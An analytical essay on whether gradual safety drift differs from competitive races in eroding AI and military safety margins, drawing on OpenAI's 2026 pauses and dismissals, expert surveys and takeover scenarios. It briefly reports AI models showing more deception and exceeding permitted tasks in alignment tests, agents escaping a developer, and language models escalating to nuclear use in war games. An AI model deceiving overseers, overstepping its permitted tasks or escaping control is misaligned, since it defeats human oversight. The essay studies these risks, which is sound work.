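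Competition for employees may even have encouraged caution. Several senior people responsible for safety had recently left OpenAI, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Rivals can attract a company's staff as well as its customers, and staff know far more about how carefully the company works. This pressure favours caution only while other employers look more careful or researchers would rather leave the industry than stay.

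Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position loses less by postponing a training run, because it can use the computers to serve customers. The safety concerns may still have been sincere, but a pause would be weaker evidence of what OpenAI would sacrifice for safety.

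### Three dismissed researchers

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over what it called a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides.

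Korbak said he had been told he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the breach at Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. In their letter, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

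The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't said exactly what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling, and it may have legal reasons for that. It would help to know how the company treated employees who broke the same rules in work unrelated to safety.

The dismissals could affect safety even if they were justified. The researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about their removal had discouraged open disagreement. Suppose ten employees notice a fault in a new model and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, so the chance that nobody does is about 3%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, the chance that nobody reports the fault rises to 35%. In practice the employees' reactions would not be independent, and if they all became afraid together, silence would be even more likely.

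A survey at Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes recorded how many safety staff felt undue pressure and feared the consequences of reporting it. No comparable public survey exists for OpenAI from before and after October 2026, so the researchers' fear is reasonable but isn't based on a measured decline.

### A cancelled release and worried staff

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had meanwhile shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Journal reported more deception than before and more trouble keeping the model to permitted tasks. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected scientists'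 responses to the decision.

This is the strongest single piece of evidence that a leading company still had a working safety limit. The company tested a nearly finished product, disliked the result and gave up a launch while rivals were selling competing models. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before anyone continues a large reinforcement learning run. It described the full version, in which a developer argues from evidence that a run is safe enough, as a goal.

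The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, perhaps a month after its predecessor was due. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The later model may have passed the tests that the earlier one failed. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests to be sure that the standard hadn't changed.

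A week later Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

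The two reports are compatible. A company can have strict standards for release and still build models that it doesn't know how to control. In that case, the margin could be growing for the public while shrinking inside the laboratory. Agents can escape from a developer before any customer has used the model, as they did in July, so measuring the length of testing before release would miss much of the danger.

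The employees' doubts are also evidence against drift, at least among those who spoke to Axios, because people who have come to regard a danger as normal don't ask their employer to stop. The executives who make the decisions may see things differently, and alarm in one part of an organisation doesn't always fully reach the top, as the experience of the engineers who worked on Challenger's seals shows.

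### Do officers have less time to decide?

The most direct measure of safety margins in militaries would be how long people have to check a warning or approve an attack. Governments don't publish these figures, so the evidence is about plans, rules and simulations.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo dated 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating. Ten months is fast for a new military command, possibly because of rivalry with other powers. But the command could weaken human control of drones or strengthen it, for instance by imposing one set of rules on programmes that each had their own.

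The U.S. Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every target, and it sets no minimum time for a decision. An officer could go from ten minutes of deliberation to ten seconds without any change in the policy. This safety margin could easily shrink over time, because no one would appear to be breaking a written limit.

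International rules are developing slowly. The Science Diplomat reports that on 21 November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a draft, and governments haven't decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If both timetables hold, the American command will have been operating for about a year when the draft is due. This timing is consistent with the Center's fear that no country wants to limit itself first, but it isn't evidence that any country has already removed people from decisions.

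Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight countries, each run by a language model. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in a few cases models used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer AI models play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, and no model ever surrendered.

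Those alarming numbers come from simulated games. Nothing is at stake for a model in a simulated war, and it may have learned from novels and strategy books to expect that somebody will use the weapons in a nuclear crisis. Payne's models also played against each other, without human advisers. The experiments are a good reason not to hand such decisions to language models, but they can't show that a military has done so or that officers have less time to think.

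### Visible trade-offs and hidden drift

| Episode | Most likely classification | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter tests at OpenAI, 2023–2025 | Undecided between trade-off, revised judgement and drift | Test lengths and reasons for the models in between |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Trade-off planned in advance, with no erosion until OpenAI uses it | Records of how rivals' models affect ordinary decisions |
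| OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, 2025 | Revised judgement of risk, on OpenAI's account | The evidence behind the decision |
| Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause, 2026 | Knowing trade-off, though Anthropic thinks it makes the world safer | Whether the old rule would have required a pause |
| Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring before July 2026 | Undecided between misjudgement and drift | Earlier proposals to monitor every run |
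| OpenAI's pause in August 2026 | No erosion, though perhaps less than it had promised | A definition of "halt" |
| Three dismissals, October 2026 | Undecided | The alleged violations, and staff surveys |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No erosion | The same test results for GPT-6.2 |
| American and international military plans, 2026 | Undecided | Decision times in exercises, year by year |

None of these episodes is clearly drift, but that may be because drift is harder for outsiders to detect. A manager who knowingly makes a trade-off often has to explain it to somebody, and the explanation can become public, whereas people who drift have nothing to explain. If there were ten cases of each, and outsiders could recognise eight of the trade-offs but only one of the drifts, they might wrongly conclude that drift was rare.

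The choice of companies also skews the evidence. OpenAI accounts for most of the table partly because it publishes a lot about its failures and its employees often talk to journalists. A developer that published nothing would have an empty row even if its safety margin were the thinnest.

### What 272 experts expected

Experts on AI risk considered competition one of the most serious dangers before the events of 2026. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then change their own.

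The experts judged 24 types of risk over the following five years. One was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and deploy AI and become more likely to release unsafe systems. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

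The experts put the average harm from competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 if companies and governments carried on as they were. That was level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The table shows the average chance they gave to a catastrophe in that case, and the chance if everyone made practical and affordable efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With practical efforts |
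|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts thus regarded competition as very dangerous but unusually easy to mitigate. Their estimated chance of a catastrophe falls by more than half for competitive dynamics and by less than half for the other three risks. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher scores have more room to fall, but that can't be the whole explanation here, since competitive dynamics started with the lowest chance of the four. The researchers also left "pragmatic" efforts deliberately vague, so the experts may have had different measures in mind, from a treaty between rivals to better documentation.

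The results only partially support the Center's view that a failure to end AI races is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. The experts gave three other risks a higher chance of catastrophe, although the margins of error overlap, and a $100 billion loss is far less than extinction. An expert could also count the same disaster under more than one risk, for example if a race led a company to release a model that terrorists then used as a weapon.

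The percentages are best read as a measure of concern. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. In earlier studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher chances than the most accurate general forecasters did. In their definition, Saeri and colleagues also assume that competition makes unsafe releases more likely. The experts estimated how much harm this would do, not whether anyone's safety margin had already shrunk.

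## Is drift under competition a different theory from a race?

Drift and a race are different explanations of how an organisation loses its safety margin. They lead to different expectations about what would happen if a rival disappeared or if all competitors accepted the same rule. But competition often creates the pressure that causes drift, and writers on AI had described gradual erosion under competition for years before the Center borrowed Rasmussen's idea. Both explanations need a further premise to show why the resulting accident would be a global catastrophe.

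### Three ways to lose a safety margin

Suppose the average AI model on the market used to get ten weeks of testing and now gets two. Managers may have cut the tests because they feared a rival would launch first. Companies that had always tested for two weeks may have grown faster than the more careful ones. Or the tests may have become a few days shorter with each launch, because nothing went wrong and the staff came to see the shorter test as normal.

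| | Knowing choice (race model) | Selection | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people know | That they are taking a risk, and roughly how large it is | Possibly nothing about the risk or the competition | What they save, but not how much safety they lose |
| What reduces safety | Fear that a rival will win | Faster growth of careless firms, or of AI systems with fewer limits | Pressure to save money and effort, plus a record without accidents |
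| How it unfolds | Quickly when a rival gets close, or step by step as each side answers the other | Over several generations of products | Over years, through small changes that become normal |
| Does it need a rival? | Yes | It needs competing versions, though one firm may own them all | No, but a rival can speed it up |

Real cases don't always fit one column. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and early commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, 2019). They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving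 unit.

The engineers chose to disable the brake, partly because of rivals. But a chief executive can also demand progress at a company that has no competitors. We can't tell from the disabled brake whether the engineers thought they were risking people's lives or believed the car was safe enough without it.

### If the rival disappears

In race models, a developer without a rival has no reason to take less than full precautions. If fear of losing was the only reason for shortening the tests, they should return to ten weeks once the rival has gone. If selection was the reason, the decline should stop but not reverse, because the only company left is the one that always tested for two weeks. If drift was the reason, the staff would see no need to lengthen a test that seems to work, and the next tight budget could shorten it further.

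A failure to recover doesn't prove drift, though. Testing takes money as well as time, which the simplest race models leave out, so a monopolist might knowingly keep the shorter test because it is cheaper. Or the experienced testers may have left. Asking the managers what they believe would help, because a manager who admits that two weeks is too short but won't pay for more hasn't drifted.

The first nuclear test, in July 1945, fits neither idea well. A senior Manhattan Project scientist had calculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and burn the whole Earth. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Robert Oppenheimer thought the calculation was probably wrong but remained deeply worried, and that the team debated it until the day of the test. The scientists were still aware of the danger, so this wasn't drift. They also no longer had a serious rival in building the bomb. The project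 had begun out of fear that Germany might build one, and Germany had surrendered two months before the test, although the war with Japan continued. People can evidently go on accepting a risk after the race that first justified it has ended.

### If everyone can see the safety boundary

The players in the simplest race model already know how much risk they are taking, so showing them the safety boundary would change nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies may race because they underestimate the danger, and learning the true risk could stop them. Better information would therefore affect such a race much as it would affect drift. It would affect selection only if it reached the people who decide which products grow, such as customers, who might choose a safer model if they could see how close each one was to its boundary.

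Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy for drift was to find the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible, and let people practise working near them. He didn't expect this to make people keep further away, but he thought working close to a known boundary could be safer than demanding a large margin, because large margins tend to shrink unpredictably under pressure.

Suppose a plant's staff try to stay 20 units from the boundary, but their estimates of where it lies have a standard deviation of 15. If the errors follow a bell curve, the plant has about a 9% chance of already being past the boundary. Better measurements then reduce the standard deviation to 2, and the staff let the plant run just 5 units from the estimated boundary. The chance falls to 0.6%, although an observer who looked only at the intended margin would think safety had got worse.

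For AI this test is mostly hypothetical, because developers don't know where the boundary is. But hearing about either theory might change how people behave. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Belief in a race could fulfil itself in the same way, because a company that expects its rivals to hurry will hurry too. Belief in drift is more likely to defeat itself, because people who expect their standards to slip may check them, although a company could also discuss drift without changing what it does.

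### If every rival accepts the same rule

Suppose two countries agree that their AI laboratories will test every model for ten weeks. If the problem is a race, the agreement removes the disadvantage of testing. Each side could still gain by cheating in secret, so the agreement should last as long as inspectors are likely to catch cheating. If the problem is selection, the laboratories that grow fastest will be those that satisfy the wording of the rule with the least effort, for example by running undemanding tests for ten weeks.

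Drift would undermine the agreement differently. If staff in both countries bend the rule as Rasmussen described, finding sensible reasons to trim the tests by 5% each year, ten weeks of testing will shrink to six in a decade.

Nobody has cheated in the usual sense, and neither country has gained a lead. A country that suspects cheating has a strong reason to investigate, because the other side may be getting ahead, but neither country has that reason when both become less careful together. Inspectors who compared the two laboratories would find them equally careful, and would notice the decline only by comparing both with the original ten weeks.

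The same problem could affect one of the Center's proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that nations could develop advanced AI in a single joint project, as they do particle physics at CERN. This would reduce the risk of an arms race. But a joint project would still have budgets, deadlines and governments waiting for results, and its staff could get used to small shortcuts as NASA's did. If the member countries didn't trust each other and each sent its own inspectors, the project might have a protection that NASA lacked.

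### If investigators can read the records

A company that knowingly gambles may leave a document that mentions its rival, while selection among companies shows up only in market shares. A drifting company's files would contain records of many routine changes but no decision to accept a catastrophe.

Rasmussen's field studies help explain why such a decision may be missing. He found it very difficult to isolate decisions in everyday work, because experienced people choose among familiar actions using only the information they need to tell those actions apart, and rarely analyse the whole situation. But a missing document is weak evidence of drift, because people also avoid writing down risks that a court might blame them for. A series of justifications that each compared the new practice with the previous one, and never with the original standard, would be stronger evidence. NASA's engineers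 left such a record in their reviews of the shuttle's damaged seals.

A reader's comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, suggests borrowing a scale from the law. The scale descends from harm that someone intends, to harm that someone accepts as a known side effect, to recklessness, where people know there is a chance of harm, to negligence, where they should have known, and finally to accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee. Knowingly risking harm in a race is reckless, while drift could be negligence or an accident, depending on what the people involved could reasonably have noticed.

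Another commenter objects to the essay's description of the Uber crash as partly an accident. The commenter argues that the engineers must have realised the car would be less safe, though they may have told themselves that it made little difference. If they repeated this often enough to believe it, a knowing choice would have turned into drift.

### Where the predictions differ

| Test | Knowing choice | Selection | Drift |
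|---|---|---|---|
| The rival disappears | Safety recovers, unless precautions are also expensive | The decline stops, but safety doesn't recover | Safety stays low or keeps falling |
| Everyone sees the boundary | Little changes, unless people had underestimated the danger | Little changes, unless customers care | People work more safely, perhaps with a smaller margin |
| All rivals accept one rule | Compliance lasts while inspectors can catch cheats | Firms that meet the wording most cheaply grow | Everyone's compliance slips together |
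| Investigators read the records | They find a risk weighed against losing | They find changing market shares | They find small changes, each compared with the last |

All three processes reduce safety when several rivals are competing, nobody knows where the boundary is, and no common rule binds the rivals. AI companies have worked in roughly these conditions since the Center first made its argument, so any of the three could explain why a company tests less than it used to. The most informative evidence would come from a company that had pulled far ahead of its rivals, or from an agreement that had been in force for several years.

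### The case that drift is the race again

Rasmussen's own account supports the view that drift is just another name for the race. He attributed his main examples to pressure for cost-effectiveness in a competitive environment, and without that competition, much of the pressure in his account would be weaker. By 2023, when the Center cited him, writers on AI and related subjects had also described most of what drift under competition involves.

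The blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes "multipolar traps", collective action problems in which competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value. These traps involve both choice, because competitors can decide to make the sacrifice, and selection, because those who refuse may fail. The Center's argument about companies describes a trap of this kind in which they sacrifice safety.

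Alexander's idea of a multipolar trap doesn't clearly include drift. He asks, in a passage quoted in *Notes From Moloch*, "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" People caught in a multipolar trap know that something is wrong but can't escape alone. People in a drifting organisation think the system is working, so they don't hate it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account is harder to distinguish from drift. They argued that people who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse look only at the last step before the harm. They proposed also looking at structural causes, such as the European railways that some historians think contributed to the First World War. The railways' interlocking timetables required armies to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so the railways added to the danger while working as intended.

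Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that in many such situations, the risk would have been about the same if any one person had behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. Rasmussen had earlier made nearly the same point about the slip that triggers an industrial accident.

The Uber example also shows that their idea of structure covers career pressure inside a company as well as pressure from the market, so it can include drift that happens without a rival. But *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that structure is best understood as a way of looking at risks rather than a separate type of risk, since accidents and misuse can have structural causes too. Drift and races can therefore both be structural, in that incentives matter in both, and still be different processes.

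The same essay equates the avalanche idea with the AI researcher Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process", which leads to much the same result whichever people or machines take part. Critch used the idea in 2021 to describe how a world with many AI systems could go wrong without any one of them being to blame. In a later version by Critch and Stuart Russell, quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), companies automate themselves to work faster and prefer to trade with other automated companies. People can't agree on when to slow down. The companies eventually form a closed "production web" that has no economic reason to protect human well-being and becomes harmful.

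The production web develops gradually, but competition drives it throughout. Slow change is therefore not enough to distinguish drift from a race.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) comes closer to drift. Its first part describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure". Managers can measure costs and launch dates far more easily than the distance to a safety boundary, so better tools could improve costs and launch dates while that distance shrinks unnoticed. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists Christiano's story among those in which competitive pressure plays a key part, but his opening statement gives measurement as the cause, and a monopoly could have the same problem.

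*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* challenges this story by questioning whether AI systems are likely enough to pursue measurable goals far beyond the point where those goals match what people want. But its author considers none of the objections decisive.

A defender of the race account could also try to build drift into a race model by letting companies learn from experience. Suppose a company starts by estimating the risk of disaster at 10%, as if it had seen one disaster in ten launches. After *n* more launches without a disaster, its estimate falls to 1/(10 + *n*). If an expensive precaution seems worthwhile only while the estimated risk is at least 4%, the company drops it after 16 clean launches, when the estimate is 3.8%. If a rival makes delay more costly, so that the precaution seems worthwhile only at 8% or more, the company drops it after three clean launches.

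Every step in this example looks like a sensible choice. Competition makes the company drop its precaution much sooner, but the company would have dropped it eventually without a rival. The company also makes a mistake that a player in the usual race model can't make, by treating its clean launches, which all took place with the precaution in force, as good evidence about the risk without it.

### The case that drift is something different

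That mistake allows drift to explain dangerous conduct by people who would refuse to gamble. A board might reject a proposal to raise the yearly risk of a disaster from 1% to 10%. Over ten years, the same board might approve 25 small changes, each of which raises the existing risk by a tenth. The yearly risk would then be 10.8%, though at any point the directors could honestly have said they were unwilling to accept a 10% risk.

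The distinction between drift and a race matters for the Center's argument because its military example begins with leaders who know they face a 10% chance of extinction. Critics can object that sensible leaders would never accept such odds, but that objection doesn't apply to drift, in which nobody ever knows the odds.

The drift theory also predicts that safety margins will erode under a monopoly or a joint international project, where the usual race model predicts safety. It resembles other theories in which catastrophe builds up gradually instead of happening in one decisive event.

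In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts the familiar story of a superintelligent machine that suddenly takes over with an "accumulative" path, in which many smaller harms weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh imagines the world of 2040 after years of AI-generated propaganda, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust one another can't restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

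In both Kasirzadeh's account and Rasmussen's, defences wear away until an event that a healthier system might have survived sets off a disaster. Kasirzadeh writes that small incidents can "diminish safety margins". But Rasmussen's account depends on people in an organisation adapting to save money or effort. Several of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario are deliberate attacks, which weaken society whether or not anyone has become used to them. Drift is therefore only one way for damage to accumulate.

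*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts gradual loss of control in its own category and describes it as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents. In its example, AI takes over human work until people can no longer afford what they need to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues developed the fullest version of that theory. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. A government, for example, depends on citizens to pay taxes and on soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI does most of the work, this dependence weakens, and people could lose their influence without any machine trying to seize it.

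Competition between companies and between states is one of the forces in this account, as it is in the Center's. But some of the other forces don't depend on competition. Governments would like cheaper administration and might prefer AI officials who never challenge an order on grounds of conscience, and even a world government with no enemies could want both. People may also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary.

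This supports the idea that a dangerous decline can continue after a race has ended, but it is weaker support for Rasmussen's kind of drift. Kulveit and colleagues think that people might notice the decline and still fail to stop it, because companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They also expect those who resist the pressure to lose their places to those who don't, which is selection. People could also slowly lose control of the whole without any accident, while production kept rising and every AI system did what its owner asked.

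Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. But people organise, strike, vote and fight over new technology, and their resistance can slow or reverse a trend. Jedlička expects the approach of very powerful AI to cause social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives.

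The objection applies to the crudest version of drift too. Rasmussen counted safety campaigns as a force that pushes back, but he said little about employees who resign or regulators who step in. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 and the alarm among AI companies' employees partly support Jedlička. But people have to notice a problem before they can oppose it, and visible accidents are more likely to provoke opposition than a safety margin that shrinks quietly.

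### Pressure from the race, accidents through drift

The two ideas may explain different parts of the same process. Competition would explain why managers want to save time, and drift would explain how their small savings add up to an accident that none of them would have chosen.

This view fits the two sentences in the Center's textbook that connect competition with a change in what developers believe. It also explains why both ideas can seem right about the same company. But it doesn't cover every case, since neither Bhopal nor Challenger depended on a race. A race can also cause a disaster without drift, if a leader knowingly takes a gamble and loses.

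Drift at one company can also put competitive pressure on others, even if the first company wasn't trying to win anything. A company that slowly gets used to short tests may make them look normal to the rest of the industry. Its rivals can then point to its practice to defend their own, as an executive does in the Center's story about a weak safety culture.

Researchers could test this intermediate view by asking a company's testers before every launch how long the tests should last. If managers cut the tests from ten weeks to two soon after a rival's launch and the testers still say they need ten, then the testers, at least, know the company is making a trade-off. If the testers' answer falls to two after several launches without trouble, they have drifted, unless better tools have made the shorter tests just as good. If their answer stays at two after the rival has fallen behind, the drift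 no longer depends on the race.

No AI company has published such a record. Keeping one would take little effort, but the answers would have to be confidential, because testers who feared for their jobs might give the figure their managers preferred.

### Why would the accident be global?

Most accidents caused by drift, such as the Zeebrugge disaster and the loss of Challenger, have been local. Race models don't explain the scale of a disaster either. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a failure by the winning team leaves every team with nothing. Both theories need a further premise, about the technology or the world that depends on it, to get from a thin safety margin to a global catastrophe.

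One possible premise is that a single failure can do unlimited damage, for instance if an AI system helps someone release a deadly pathogen or copies itself faster than people can shut it down. On that premise, the system's capabilities determine the size of the disaster, and a race or drift only makes it more likely that somebody will let it happen.

Another is that modern societies are so closely connected that a failure in one place spreads everywhere. Rasmussen was already worried about this in 1997, noting that industrial plants were getting larger and that computer networks let one decision have rapid effects around the world. He cited the turbulence that computerised trading caused on Wall Street in 1987. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more integrated and that COVID-19 showed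 how quickly a local crisis can become global.

Connections can explain why a disaster spreads, but not why people would never recover from it. COVID-19 reached almost every country, and most of the economies it disrupted were growing again within two years. Connections can also help with recovery, since countries that trade can send each other vaccines and spare parts.

For a catastrophe to be existential, people must also lose the ability to undo it. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, that people might build a collective system much more powerful than themselves and eventually be unable to reverse the change, because almost all the actors in the world would be AIs that didn't want them to. Kulveit and colleagues give a related reason. Even the worst governments of the past needed human workers and soldiers, so they tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human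 needs. A state that ran on AI might not face that limit.

This premise is much more speculative than anything in Rasmussen's work, because no society has yet managed without human labour. Critch still considers it likely. In a 2024 estimate quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, he gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. The figure is a personal judgement, and it depends on people failing to change course for many years.

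Smaller accidents might persuade competitors to restore their safety margins. Suppose that these accidents happen 100 times as often as catastrophes, and that each has a 50% chance of persuading them. The chance that a catastrophe comes before the correction is then 1 in 51, or about 2%. If each small accident has only a 1% chance of persuading them, the chance of a catastrophe coming first rises to 50%.

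Races and drift could both make people worse at learning from small accidents. A company in a race may understand the danger an accident reveals but be afraid to stop, while people who have drifted may take a narrow escape as proof that their precautions work. Either a race or drift could therefore make a catastrophe more likely, even after many warnings. But the calculation assumes that a catastrophe is possible, which depends on what AI systems can do and how much control people have given them.

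## Does the explanation change who is responsible and what should be done?

An executive who knowingly takes a risk to beat a rival is at fault in a different way from one who fails to notice that precautions are weakening. The two faults also need different remedies. A rule that binds every competitor can remove the reason to take the risk, but people may still follow it a little less carefully each year.

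### Does pressure excuse the people who give in to it?

In the *Overview*, Hendrycks and colleagues write that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic care about safety, but that these values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". Executives accused of rushing out a dangerous model could quote that sentence in their defence, because it seems unfair to blame them if competition made the decision inevitable.

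The sentence is too strong. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and gave up a launch in September, so its managers evidently had some freedom to be cautious, even though competition made caution harder. A lorry driver who speeds because the company dismisses anyone who arrives late has a partial excuse, but still shares the blame for a crash with whoever set the timetable.

Looking beyond the individual can even add to the blame on the company. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. According to Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Tesla's first statement emphasised that drivers must stay engaged. American investigators agreed that both Brown and the lorry driver had made errors, but they also found that the car's design let Brown rely too heavily on the automation.

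Rasmussen suggests asking whether the people in charge are committed to safety and whether they are aware of its limits in their daily work. A manager who gambles in a race lacks commitment. Managers in a drifting organisation may lack only awareness, and how much to blame them depends on whether they should have found out. A chief executive who never asked how testing had changed over ten launches has a weaker excuse than a tester who joined after the ninth, because the chief executive could have ordered a comparison of the tests.

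Blaming the right person won't necessarily prevent the next accident. If a board dismisses a chief executive for rushing, the successor will face the same rivals. Still, punishment can help even when the cause is structural, because executives who expect to lose their jobs or face a court for recklessness have a reason to resist competitive pressure.

### Can talk of a race start one?

The Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of describing AI development as a race. They accepted that the race language reflected real changes in strategy, but looked for other descriptions that might encourage cooperation. Essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) also warn that the idea of an arms race can be self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate.

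The payoff table for two AI firms shows when talk could have this effect. Without penalties, each firm gains by cutting its tests whatever it believes about the other, so talk changes nothing. With a fine of 3 for cutting tests, a firm does better to test fully if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will test fully, it can expect −3.8 from testing and −4.2 from cutting. If alarming speeches lower its estimate to 40%, it can expect −5.2 from testing and −4.8 from cutting. Both firms may then cut their tests, although only their beliefs about each other have changed.

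Race talk can also discourage legislators from imposing a penalty. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such talk has limited regulation at home and reduced international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although he gave other reasons. Companies that help defeat a common rule have a poor excuse if they later say its absence forced them to hurry.

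The critics also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Transformer notes that China's main plan for AI doesn't mention superintelligence or AGI and concentrates on using AI across the economy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also finds little public sign of such a race. It adds that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which is odd for a country in an all-out race.

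This evidence is less independent than it looks. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues cite him. Public plans also wouldn't reveal a secret programme. Even if the critics are right, they weaken the Center's argument about states more than its argument about companies. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that a race to AGI exists, but mainly among companies based in the United States.

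### What would slow a race?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose common safety regulation, because a company risks less by being careful when its rivals must be careful too. They want AI regulators to act before a catastrophe, rather than after deaths, as people often say happened with aviation rules. They also want rules that favour companies with higher safety standards over those with better lawyers, and regulators who don't depend on large companies for their expertise.

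International coordination would do the same for states. Hendrycks and colleagues think the most effective agreements would include strong verification and enforcement, which may be the hardest part to achieve. Rendall and colleagues note that states might refuse the necessary monitoring, and that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware eventually. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contributors consider traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI. They suggest alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

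Joint research on safety may be easier, because neither side would have to trust the other to slow down. Rendall and colleagues think it could succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail, and that it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research also gives firms less reason to race.

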